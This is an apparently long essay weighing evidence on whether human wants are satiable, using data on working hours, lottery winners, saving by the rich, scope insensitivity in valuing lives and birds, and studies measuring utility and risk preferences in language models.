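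His forecast was plausible when he made it. The full-time American working week had fallen from about 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and average hours were just under 39 by 1970. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* argues that hours stopped falling in the 1980s because the well-off took most of the gains from higher productivity. In Britain, however, men's hours fell by another 10 percent between 1981 and 2011. The argument also fits poorly with the data on who works longest. In 1974, British men with little education did 356 minutes of paid work a day, averaged over the whole week, and highly educated men did 320. By 2014 the figures were 318 and 332, so highly educated men, who could best afford to work less, were working more than before.

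Keynes was thinking of men, but women's paid work has increased. Between 1930 and 1970, American men aged 25 to 54 cut their paid work from 44.7 hours a week to 40.1, while women of the same age increased theirs from 10.1 hours to 15.7. Together, an average man and woman therefore did about an hour more paid work a week in 1970 than in 1930.

Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week looks more accurate when free time is measured over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more hours of leisure and housework over his life than one in 1931, largely because he could expect 16 years of retirement instead of five. If Keynes had combined his fifteen-hour week with the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s predicted, he would have forecast a rise of 53 percent. Expected leisure alone rose by 42 percent, less than the implied forecast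 of 57 percent, because Keynes would not have guessed how much housework men would do. Avenir Suisse, a Swiss think tank, estimates that a 20-year-old student today will average about 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930.

Most of the British gain in time outside paid work comes from living longer, which is weak evidence of what people want. The 20-year-old of 2011 could expect about 72,000 more waking hours than his predecessor but only 27,000 fewer hours of paid work. Average weekly paid work from age 20 until death fell from about 43 hours to 26. A fifteen-hour week with retirement at 65 would have cut it to about 13.

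### Why hours fell so little

A higher wage has two opposite effects on how long people want to work. It makes them richer, so they have less need of another hour's pay. Economists call this the income effect. It also makes time off more expensive, because each free hour means giving up more pay. This is the substitution effect. Keynes implicitly assumed that the income effect would be much larger.

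The balance depends on η. People work until another hour's pay, whose value is the hourly wage multiplied by c^(−η), with c for income, is worth no more to them than the hour's unpleasantness. If work is as unpleasant as it ever was, that value stays the same while income grows, and

η = ln(growth in hourly pay) / ln(growth in income)

In Britain, income per person grew 5.15-fold while men's hours fell by 26 percent, so income per hour worked grew about sevenfold. That gives an η (a measure of how fast extra income loses value as people get richer) of about 1.2, close to the 1.26 that Layard and colleagues estimated from happiness surveys. For people to work fifteen hours a week and have eight times the income of 1931, hourly pay would have to rise nearly 26-fold, which implies an η of about 1.6. With four times the income, η would have to be about 1.8. By this estimate, Keynes was right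 that extra goods lose value as people get richer, but he overestimated how fast.

The calculation is crude because it uses income per person in place of a man's wage, and ignores taxes and the growth in women's paid work. If jobs have become more pleasant, people may be staying at work partly because they like it, and the true η is higher.

Crafts adds that people also work to save for longer retirements, a reason economists had overlooked. A British man who reached 65 in 1931 could expect to live another 11.4 years, compared with 18.3 in 2011, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings to live equally well. For a man with a pension worth two thirds of his final salary, working half-time from 55 to 65 would have cost nearly nine years' full pay in lost wages and pension at 1931 life expectancy, and eleven years' at 2011 life expectancy. Some of the work people do in middle age therefore pays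 for free time later, and is not evidence that they want more goods.

People do not choose their hours freely. Many employers offer only full-time jobs, and in a 1994 survey 53 percent of British men had a maximum retirement age. A man who would have given up a fifth of his pay for a free day each week may never have had the option.

### What lottery winners do

A lottery prize makes someone richer without changing her hourly wage, so her response shows the income effect alone. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players through tax records. Most had won small sums, but almost 1,500 prizes were above a million kronor, or about $140,000. As in the Swedish study of winners' well-being, they compared only people with the same chance of winning each prize.

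Winners earned about $1.10 less each year for every $100 won. Their earnings fell almost at once and were still lower ten years later. A $140,000 prize reduced yearly earnings by about 5.5 percent and the working week by 1.3 hours, and made winners about two percentage points less likely to work at all. It added roughly 21 percent to a typical winner's lifetime resources but lowered after-tax income from work by only 3.6 percent. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, and larger prizes had about the same effect per krona as smaller ones.

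American lottery winners cut their earnings more than Swedish winners do. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, studied 90,731 people of working age who won at least $30,000 in state lotteries. Their households earned $2.30 less each year for every $100 won after tax, compared with about $1.30 in Sweden when winners' spouses are included. The researchers also spread each prize over the winner's remaining years to see how households used the money. For each extra dollar a year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax and spent 60 cents more.

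Richer lottery winners gave up more earnings to work less. Households in the top quarter by income earned $3.10 less a year per $100 won, compared with $1.30 less in the bottom quarter, which spent most of the extra money on consumption. One would expect this if extra goods lose value faster than extra free time as people get richer. But a surgeon also loses more pay per hour off than a cleaner does, so the surgeon's earnings would fall further even if both took the same time off.

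American prize winners spent more than half of each year's extra money on more goods. Someone who already had all the goods she wanted would have no reason to do this, so most winners were not satiated. But only about one in ten prizes exceeded $200,000 after tax, so the study provides little evidence about what people would do with enough to live on for the rest of their lives.

### Spending on single goods

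An Engel curve plots how much people spend on a good, or how much of it they buy, against their income. It is named after the German statistician Ernst Engel, who reported in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food. Satiation would appear as a curve that stops rising. The share spent on a good can fall while the curve is still rising. If a family's income doubles and its spending on food rises by half, the share going to food falls by a quarter even though the family is buying more.

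Demand for food comes close to being satiable when measured by quantity, because people can eat only so much. Spending on food, however, kept rising with income. Americans spent about 17 percent of their disposable income on food in 1960 and about 10 percent in 2000, but their real incomes more than doubled, so the amount they spent still rose. A growing part of it went to restaurants. People who had enough to eat were paying for better ingredients and for someone else to cook and wash up.

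The same is true of many household goods. Most families in rich countries own a washing machine and few want two, but they may pay more for a quiet one. Demand for housing shows less sign of levelling off. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2025) finds that wealthier Norwegians own more housing relative to their incomes. It models housing as a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share on it as they become better off.

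New goods take up much of the remaining money. In 1930 nobody could buy a colour television, a course of antibiotics or a mobile phone, so an Engel curve drawn that year could not have included them. New goods can also make free time more valuable, so innovation doesn't always lead people to work longer hours. Crafts cites research suggesting that cheaper and more varied recreation helped make retirement more enjoyable in the late twentieth century. British men's holidays grew from 2.2 weeks a year in 1931 to 5.8 weeks in 2011.

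Together, these changes left total demand growing almost as fast as income. British consumer spending per person was 4.7 times as high in 2011 as in 1931. Over those eighty years, people satisfied individual wants, but their total demand kept rising. This rules out general satiation at the incomes Britons had by 2011, but not at ten times those incomes.

### Energy and materials

Spending can also grow without using more physical resources, as when people pay for piano lessons or a better-written television series. Energy use per person in the United States is lower than at its peak in the 1970s, although Americans are now much richer. Some of the decline comes from importing goods made with energy used abroad. Counting that energy raises the total for most rich countries and makes the decline smaller, but energy use per person still appears to have levelled off in several of them.

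Between 1990 and the 2008 financial crisis, many rich countries' direct use of materials such as metal ores, timber and crops grew slowly or not at all. But use generally kept rising with GDP when researchers also counted the raw materials used to make imported goods, including the ore and fuel that never left the exporting country.

Neither trend measures wants directly. A family that insulates its house can use less gas and keep the house warmer than before, yet still want it warmer. A family that turns down the heating because gas is expensive also uses less, even though it wants more heat.

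### How much the rich save

If people eventually run out of things to buy, the rich should save a larger share of their incomes than others. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) found that they do in *Do the Rich Save More?*, which measured saving as the growth in American households' wealth between 1983 and 1989. Among households headed by someone in their forties, the median saving rate was 1 percent of income in the bottom fifth by income, 24 percent in the top fifth, 37 percent in the top 5 percent and 51 percent in the top 1 percent.

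People save more in unusually good years, which could make high earners look thriftier than they are. Dynan and her co-authors therefore used the value of each household's vehicles as a sign of its normal income. The median saving rate still rose from 3 percent in the bottom fifth to 29 percent in the top fifth. The estimates were erratic at the very top, with 51 percent for the top 5 percent and 36 percent for the top 1 percent, because the whole sample had only 728 households.

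More recent American evidence is similar. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* describes research by Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, who found that the top tenth of earners save at a much higher rate than everyone else, and that their rate has been growing faster.

Much of this saving may not involve any decision to save. If a woman keeps shares that rise in price, her wealth grows, so she counts as saving even if she spends her whole salary. Fagereng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who each earn $100,000, not counting gains in asset prices, and set aside $10,000. One has no assets, and the other has $1 million in assets that rise in value by 2 percent. The first saves 10 percent of her income. The second gains another $20,000, so she saves $30,000 out of an income of $120,000, or 25 percent.

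A study of Norwegian tax records found that rising asset prices explained nearly all of the tendency for wealthier households to save a larger share of their income. When these gains were counted as saving, saving rates climbed to about 50 percent for the wealthiest 1 percent. Without them, households with positive wealth saved about 7 percent at all levels of wealth. The American pattern depends less on rising prices. In one survey that Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes used, saving without most of these gains still rose from 1 percent of income in the bottom fifth to 14 percent in the top fifth. *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, which uses American data from 2022, finds that only the top 10 to 20 percent by lifetime earnings have unusually high wealth relative to those earnings. Leaving out unrealised gains reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

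Norwegians also have generous public pensions, free health care and care in old age, so they have less need to build up savings of their own. But even a flat saving rate would not show that everyone has the same appetite for goods. In the simplest model that Fagereng and colleagues consider, with the standard utility curve and a constant interest rate, everyone saves the fraction

(r − ρ) / (ηr)

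of income, where r is the interest rate and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience. If r is 4 percent, ρ is 2 percent and η is 2, everyone saves a quarter of their income. Wealth does not appear in the formula, so the rate is the same for rich and poor whether η is above 1, which implies a ceiling on utility, or below it. Saving rates alone therefore can't reveal whether utility is bounded.

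Dynan and colleagues point out that the national saving rate did not rise over a century in which Americans became far richer, a pattern that resembles the Easterlin paradox. Middle-income families now earn what would once have put them near the top, yet they don't save at the rate the rich of that time did. Either something other than the level of income makes the rich save, or people's wants rise along with their country's income.

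### Why the rich keep so much

Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that the textbook explanation for saving, that people plan to spend the money later, can't account for how much the richest Americans save. His simulations produced far less wealth than the top 1 percent had, even when he assumed that people were very patient and also saved against bad luck. The wealth of the richest did not noticeably fall in old age either. People who want to spend everything before they die can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. If pensions and home equity are counted as annuities, the average household over 65 held 55 percent of its wealth in this form, but the richest 1 percent held only 10 percent.

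Caution might explain some of this, because a long illness can be very expensive, but few illnesses could use up a billion dollars. Caution and retirement seem to matter more for ordinary savers, and such wants have limits. *Why Do Europeans Save?* (2025) finds that people give less weight to saving for retirement in countries with generous public pensions, and less to saving as a precaution in countries with generous public health systems, apparently because the state already meets those needs.

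The evidence on whether people save to leave bequests is mixed. Advisor Perspectives (2023), an investment publication, describes research in which retired people who planned to leave little or nothing were running down their wealth, while those who planned large bequests were more likely to be increasing it. This supports the idea that people save for their heirs, though they may also plan a large bequest because they expect to have a lot left. Carroll reports that only 2 percent of the richest Americans named an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4 percent put it among their top five. Almost none of the wealthy, childless old people in his data said they usually spent more than their income. His sample of such people was small, and people may be reluctant to discuss their wills with an interviewer, but a wish to provide for children can't explain why childless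 people keep their fortunes.

Carroll concludes that rich people get something from wealth itself. He shows how this could work with a person who divides her lifetime resources between consumption and wealth that she never spends. The value she gets from consumption follows a curve with an η of 2, and the value she gets from wealth is the logarithm of one plus the amount she keeps. She spends until another dollar is worth as much to her unspent. With w as her resources, the amount she consumes is

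c = (−1 + √(1 + 4(1 + w))) / 2

unless she has less than 1 unit, in which case she spends it all.

| Lifetime resources | Consumed | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 71% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 90.4 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 9,900.5 | 99% |

The value this person gets from consumption has a ceiling, which she has nearly reached at 10,000 units, but the value she gets from wealth has no ceiling. Someone who looked only at her purchases might think she had almost everything she could want, even though her total demand for resources was unlimited. Ma and Toda (2025) prove more generally that whenever the value of additional wealth falls more slowly than the value of additional consumption, the share of each further dollar that people consume shrinks towards zero.

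Carroll recognises that economists can justify any behaviour by inventing a utility curve to fit it, so he also looks at how rich people explain themselves. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt, then the richest man in the world, said that someone with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was, and that money was "just a way of keeping score". Others spoke of power. Andrew Carnegie promised himself that he would retire once he had a certain amount, but kept making money after he reached it. These remarks are weak evidence, since famous tycoons are not typical even of the rich. Fagereng and colleagues show that standard preferences can explain their Norwegian results without a separate desire for wealth, although they don't rule out such a desire.

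Carroll admits that greed, status, power and pride in doing a job well would all produce much the same saving, but these motives have different implications for satiation. Someone who wants to be the richest person in his city needs no more once his rivals drop out, and someone who wants control of a particular company can stop when he has it. Only a desire for wealth itself would have no stopping point. Keynes called this love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and expected people to stop admiring it once they no longer needed the investment it paid for.

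A person's fortune could keep growing even if he wanted nothing more for himself. When Carroll wrote, press reports put Bill Gates's wealth at $40 billion. At a return of 10 percent a year, Gates would have had to spend more than $10 million a day on things that don't last to keep his wealth from growing. Someone with the same fortune who had all the comforts he wanted, and never thought about the rest of his money, would also have kept getting richer. He could have given the surplus away, as Carnegie did with over 90 percent of his fortune. But someone who wants to found universities and hospitals has a use for money beyond his own needs, and Carroll notes that such a person would save just as a miser does.

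## How concern for others grows with the number helped

A person who has everything she wants for herself may still want more for other people. She could spend a million dollars on cataract operations for strangers, and then another million. The number of people alive limits how many she can help, but if she also thinks it good to create happy people who would not otherwise exist, there is no obvious limit. Whether human wants are satiable therefore depends partly on how much more people care about helping a million others than about helping a thousand.

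Many studies suggest that people care only slightly more about helping many others than about helping a few. Researchers call this scope insensitivity.

### Paying to protect birds and coasts

The best-known evidence comes from research that Exxon funded after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people in Atlanta shopping malls how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in oil ponds. Each person read about only one number of birds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, which is 4 cents a bird for 2,000 birds and less than a twentieth of a cent a bird for 200,000. The median answer was $25 in all three groups.

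Each group had just under 300 people, and their answers ranged from nothing to more than $1,000, so the averages are imprecise. The true average for 200,000 birds could plausibly be anywhere from $21 lower to $37 higher than the average for 2,000. Even at the top of that range, people would pay less than one and a half times as much for a hundred times as many birds. Tight budgets can't explain this. Few people could afford $8,000 to save 200,000 birds at 4 cents each, but many who offered $25 for 2,000 birds could have paid more for 20,000.

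Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the survey also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which may have sounded similar. When he reanalysed the data without the most extreme answers, people did offer more to save a larger share of the birds. But his fitted line rises only from about $47 for a negligible share to $64 for 2%.

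Carson also lists more than 30 surveys in which separate groups of people offered to pay more for a larger benefit, such as cleaner water across the nation instead of in one region. When offers don't rise with the size of the benefit, he mostly blames small samples, vague descriptions and hurried interviews. His list refutes the claim that people always ignore scale. But most of these tests checked only whether the larger benefit drew a higher offer, so a study could pass even if the offers were far from proportional to the benefits.

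Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed a Norwegian survey that asked 1,400 people about paying a yearly tax to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. Households would pay about 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one. The scope elasticity, the percentage rise in payment for each 1 percent rise in the damage prevented, was 0.27. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers allowed for how likely respondents thought each spill was.

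Doubts about whether a goal can be achieved can look like satiation. In one survey that Carson cites, people said they would pay less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve three quarters of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all.

The value people place on helping can also grow without limit even if it responds only weakly to the number helped. If the scope elasticity stayed constant at 0.1, each tenfold increase in the number of birds would raise the value of saving them by 26 percent.

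### The value of lives saved

The value people place on human lives also levels off as the number of lives rises. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 British residents to imagine being a government minister who could give up to £100,000 to each of twelve flood projects. The table shows what the participants gave to four of the projects in the United Kingdom.

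| People saved | Average amount given | Amount per person saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | About £14,900 | £2,972 |
| 32 | About £23,100 | £721 |
| 10,812 | About £76,100 | £7.04 |

Across all the projects, the amount participants gave rose logarithmically, by roughly £14,000 for each tenfold increase in lives saved. The £100,000 limit kept them from giving in proportion to the largest numbers. But it doesn't explain why they gave only 13 percent more to save five people than to save one, because hardly anyone reached the limit on those projects. Some participants may have been guessing what each project would cost rather than deciding what the lives were worth.

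While in a brain scanner, the same participants also read headlines about people in danger. Their neural responses weakened as the number of British lives at risk grew. For lives abroad, the responses were strongest at moderate numbers. Yet when asked to allocate money, the participants gave more to save more people. How much they valued a rescue therefore did not simply follow their immediate reaction to the news.

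Other research links flat valuations to emotion. *Compassion Fade* found that both feelings and donations were greatest for a single child in need. *Frozen by stress* describes an experiment in which people offered similar sums to save one panda or four when researchers presented the animals in an emotionally vivid way.

### Comparing options side by side

People give more weight to scale when they can compare several options. Carson reports that respondents who value different amounts of the same good almost always offer more for the larger amounts. Kahneman had objected that such respondents may just be trying to look consistent. Carson replies with a Californian survey about raising the water level of Mono Lake in three steps, in which respondents were evidently thinking about what each step would do. They valued the second step more than the first, but the third much less than either,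 because it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

Even when people compare options, they do not value lives in proportion to their number. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's participants each considered all twelve projects, and their valuations still levelled off sharply as the number of lives grew. How researchers present the options does affect the results, and it can also affect measurements of AI systems' preferences.

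### Whether a larger happy population is better

Creating new lives could benefit more people than already exist, which saving lives cannot do. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 789 American adults to choose between imaginary civilisations that would last millions of years and differ only in size. One group compared civilisations where everyone was happy and the other compared ones where everyone was unhappy. Both groups then compared civilisations where everyone's life was neutral. The table shows average answers on a scale where 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger one.

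| Choice of population | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

If the value of a happy population followed the logarithm of its size, each tenfold increase would add the same amount, and the preference for the larger population should stay about the same. Instead, the preference shrank and then reversed. Participants' median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, fewer people than live in many cities, which taken literally is satiation in the strict sense.

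But ratings of neutral lives fell in much the same way, so most of the decline probably has little to do with the value of happiness. Subtracting the neutral ratings from the happy ones leaves a small preference for more people at every size (0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 points). Caviola and colleagues told participants there would be no overcrowding or resource shortages, and excluded those who did not accept this, but several still mentioned crowding in their comments. Participants might also have assumed that other people existed elsewhere.

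By contrast, people's aversion to an unhappy population grew with its size. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws on this research to argue for focusing on preventing the worst possible futures. Concern about suffering may therefore be harder to satiate than the wish for more happy people.

Other questions produced different answers. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, 46 percent of respondents ranked a larger population with excellent lives above a smaller one, but 35 percent did so when the lives were good. In another of Caviola and colleagues' studies, people rated the effect of adding one extremely happy person to a world, with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.64 for an empty world and 4.74 for a world of 10 billion people. Those 10 billion had neutral lives, so the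 study can't show whether people would want another happy person in a world that already had billions of happy people.

### Giving by the very rich

Warren Buffett wrote in 2010 that he joined the Giving Pledge because spending more than 1 percent of his fortune on himself would make him no happier, while the rest could do a great deal for others. The pledge is a promise by billionaires, not legally binding, to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills.

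By 2025 Buffett had given away more than $60 billion, which was more than his fortune when he began in 2006, and he was still worth over $100 billion. If a donor's fortune earns 10 percent a year and she gives away half of each year's return, after 20 years she has given away 1.65 times her original fortune and is 2.65 times as rich as she was at the start. A pledger's growing wealth therefore doesn't prove that she has lost interest in giving.

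Donors like Buffett and Carnegie are exceptional, and most of the very rich keep most of their money. Knowing how the share they give changes with wealth would help show how quickly the value of giving falls. Suppose a woman divides her money between herself and others, and the value of each use follows the standard formula. If η is the same for both, she gives the same share however rich she is. If the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly for giving than for her own consumption, the share she gives rises with her wealth, as the share left unspent does in Carroll's model. If the value of giving is linear, so that each dollar given is always worth the same to her, she spends a fixed amount on herself and gives away the rest.

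Few rich people behave like that, but some could still value helping others linearly while giving it very little weight. Suppose η is 1.5 for the woman's own consumption, and she always values a dollar given to others at a millionth of what a dollar for herself is worth to her when she lives on $50,000 a year. She would give nothing until she was spending $500 million a year on herself, and then give away every further dollar. Almost nobody spends that much, so we can't rule out such values from how the rich behave now.

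### Satiable concern or a mistake

Flat answers may mean that people's moral concern is itself satiable, so that beyond some number they care little about helping more. Or people may care about every bird and every life, but fail to take the numbers into account when they answer. *Beyond ordinal scales* notes that policy analysts generally treat scope insensitivity as a defect in these surveys.

Some evidence suggests that people correct their answers when they think harder. Caviola and colleagues asked 213 people to choose between 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 and larger but less happy populations. They told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to reflect carefully. When the alternative was a billion people at a happiness of 50, the average answer was 2.91 for gut reactions and 3.55 after reflection, on a scale where 4 means the two are equally good.

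Reflection made people care more about total happiness, but most of the insensitivity to large numbers remained. Among those who reflected, increasing the less happy population from 100,000 to a billion raised the average answer only from 3.28 to 3.55. Telling participants to distrust their first reaction may also have suggested to them that the researchers wanted a different answer.

Participants may also have misunderstood the questions. Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* summarises two outside reviews, and one reviewer asks whether the answers express moral views at all or are closer to random. In one of the studies, fewer than half of participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. Caviola and colleagues found the same preference for higher average happiness among those who calculated the totals correctly, so confusion can't fully explain it.

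People's intuitions about huge numbers may be reliable, although some philosophers distrust them because nobody can properly imagine a billion lives. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers the evidence on scope insensitivity and finds the case for distrust unconvincing. If Mogensen is right, someone who sees little value in ever larger populations may be expressing a considered view.

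People's concern for others is more plausibly satiable when it comes to creating lives than saving them. Someone can reasonably think the world has enough people. But if concern for saving lives ran out at 10,000, the millions of lives doctors save each year would already have exhausted it, and hardly anyone thinks the next patient's life is therefore worthless.

A third possibility is that donors partly want the satisfaction of having helped, which economists call warm glow. One donation might satisfy that want for a while, however many people it helped. Nunes and Schokkaert (2001) used questions about people's attitudes to estimate how much of the amount they said they would pay came from warm glow, then subtracted that part. If the remainder rose with the size of the benefit, warm glow would probably explain why the full amounts did not.

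A better test of satiation would be to tell people that 198,000 of the 200,000 birds are already safe and ask what they would pay to save the last 2,000. If their concern is satiable, they should offer much less than people who are told only that 2,000 birds need saving. If they offer about $80 again, the original answers were flat for some other reason. Carson warns that people may also offer less because they have already paid for something similar, so the researchers should say someone else saved the first 198,000.

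Researchers could also show people what their answers imply about the value of each bird, and let them change either answer. Someone who wanted to correct a mistake might raise her offer for 200,000 birds or lower her offer for 2,000. If she understood the numbers and still gave the same two answers a month later, that would be much better evidence that her concern levels off.

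## Preferences measured in language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing and judgements. They could learn either that people can have enough or that more is always better. Several research groups have tried to find out which by asking models the kinds of questions that economists and psychologists ask people. Here, a model "prefers" one outcome to another if it tends to pick the first, whether or not the model feels anything.

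### How a model learns values

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To continue a story about a lottery winner, it has to learn how people usually react to winning. Developers call the result a base model, and then train it further to hold a conversation. In one common method, people compare or rate its answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In another, developers write principles, and an AI system given those principles guides the model's training.

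Language models learn roughly how money relates to human happiness. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories, based on a profile of each person. Reported satisfaction rose by 0.217 points for each step up a ten-step income scale, while the models' predictions rose by 0.239 to 0.284 points. Among people with similar incomes, the predictions varied much less than the real answers.

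A language model can learn this pattern without having the preferences behind it, just as a doctor can know how much smokers enjoy cigarettes without wanting one. To find out what a model itself prefers, researchers have to ask about its own ratings and choices.

### Ratings of small gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine conversational models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They fitted a curve in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, so the feeling about £12 is 60 times as strong as the feeling about £0.20. A lower exponent gives a flatter curve.

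| How models rated the amounts | Models tested | Exponent | Strength of £12 relative to £0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 9 | 0.01–0.37 | 1.04 to 4.5 times |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 2 | 0.34–0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
| All together | 2 | 0.87–0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

The usual human figure is 0.88, or about 37 times, but it comes from people's choices between gambles, so it is not directly comparable with ratings.

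In the first row, the models look almost satiated by 20 pence, probably because they ran out of room on the rating scale. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £2 or less at 76 percent of the maximum on average, and wins of £6 or more at almost exactly the maximum. A model shown only a 20p win has no information that a £12 win will come up later. The yes/no questions in the Gallup surveys similarly left happy people no room to report being happier. The fitted curve has no ceiling, since an exponent of 0.2, for example, corresponds to an η of 0.8 in the standard formula.

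When models saw all the amounts together, they could spread their ratings across the scale. They also gave those ratings in a single numbered list, which might by itself have encouraged even spacing. But the curve partly straightened when models gave one rating at a time and could see their earlier ones, so comparison probably matters too. Marks and Vollberg found the same progression when they asked about percentage moves in a share price.

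The base model Llama 3.1 405B had an exponent of about 0.07, which suggests that the flat curve comes at least partly from pretraining text and not only from later training. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model and a slightly different set of questions.

The flat ratings did not carry over to choices. If a model's choices followed a curve with an exponent of 0.2, it would take a guaranteed 32 pence over an even chance of winning £10. Yet when the gamble had the higher average payout, five of the nine models took it at least 94 percent of the time. A model's ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than the sums of money did. Marks and Vollberg point out that choosing always involves a comparison, which may be why choices look more like the ratings that models gave when other amounts were also shown.

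### Choices between risky options

Caution over gambles is another possible sign of how fast money loses value. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an average return and a standard deviation, which measured its risk. The researchers assumed that a model values a portfolio at

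average return − β × (average return² + standard deviation²)

and estimated β (beta), which is higher for a more cautious model. All twelve models were cautious, with values of β from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 percent on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 35. By these estimates, the least cautious model would choose the second and the most cautious would choose the first.

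An investor can be cautious in this way and still always want more, as an investor with logarithmic utility does. The formula does imply satiation, though. It is the average of x − βx², where x is the return, and that curve peaks at a return of 1/(2β), beyond which a higher return would leave the model worse off. The peak is at 44 percent for the most cautious model and 161 percent for the least cautious. But the peak comes from the formula, which the researchers assumed in advance. Other things being equal, the models preferred higher returns, and no portfolio offered an average return above 18 percent, well below the lowest peak.

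The models' preferences also shifted with details that should not matter. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Given two identical portfolios, six of the seven models with publicly available weights leaned towards the first. The models' rankings of portfolios were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences was not. This complicates measuring diminishing marginal utility, which depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

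Buchanan and Foster then trained one of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios it had not seen in training, they measured values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Under their formula, the peak is at a return of 5,000 percent for the first target and 111 percent for the second. A developer can therefore make the same model look satiable or practically insatiable.

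Their models answered without reasoning first, and their formula bends the same way at every return. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, instead fitted many kinds of utility curve to models' choices between lotteries. In a typical question, one lottery paid $100 or $200 with equal probability, and the other paid $120 with 60 percent probability or $140 with 40 percent probability. The best curves correctly predicted 94 and 83 percent of new choices for two models trained to follow instructions. For two base models and two models specialised in mathematics or reasoning, they predicted only 60 to 75 percent, while random guessing would get about half right. It makes little sense to ask whether a model's utility curve has a ceiling if no curve describes its choices well.

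The best-fitting curves often had stretches where each additional dollar added more value than the last. This contradicts diminishing marginal utility, though the result may be specific to the models tested, which were small by 2026 standards.

Prompts also made a large difference. On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, one Qwen model scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with a prompt that encouraged risk, and 16 with one that encouraged caution. Wang and colleagues found that further training changed risk attitudes more reliably than prompts did.

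### Quantities of goods and lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied a wider range of outcomes. They showed models two outcomes at a time, such as "You receive a kayak" and a fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. They used many such choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

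To compare amounts of different things, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity, such as a number of lives or years of healthy life, and a and b differ from one good to another. On this curve, going from 1,000 lives to 2,000 counts for as much as going from one to two. That is far from proportional, and resembles how Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's British participants divided money between flood projects.

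The formula has no ceiling, but this is weak evidence that the models' preferences have none, because Mazeika and colleagues chose a logarithm in advance and left out the goods it fitted badly. As with income and happiness, a curve with a ceiling might have fitted about as well.

It is also unclear how well the logarithmic curve measures the value models place on lives, because it may partly reflect how easily they tell two numbers apart. The method infers the size of a utility gap partly from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. A model that valued lives in exact proportion to their number would always prefer 2,000 lives to 1,000, and two lives to one, so its choices between those pairs would not reveal that the first gap is a thousand times as large.

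Gambles give more information about the size of the gaps. Someone whose utility follows the logarithmic curve for lives saved would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10,000 or one. Someone who values each additional life equally would much prefer the gamble, which saves about 5,000 people on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that, as models get larger, the utility they assign to a gamble comes closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. This is some reason to take the gaps seriously, but it does not establish that the logarithmic curve correctly describes how models value lives.

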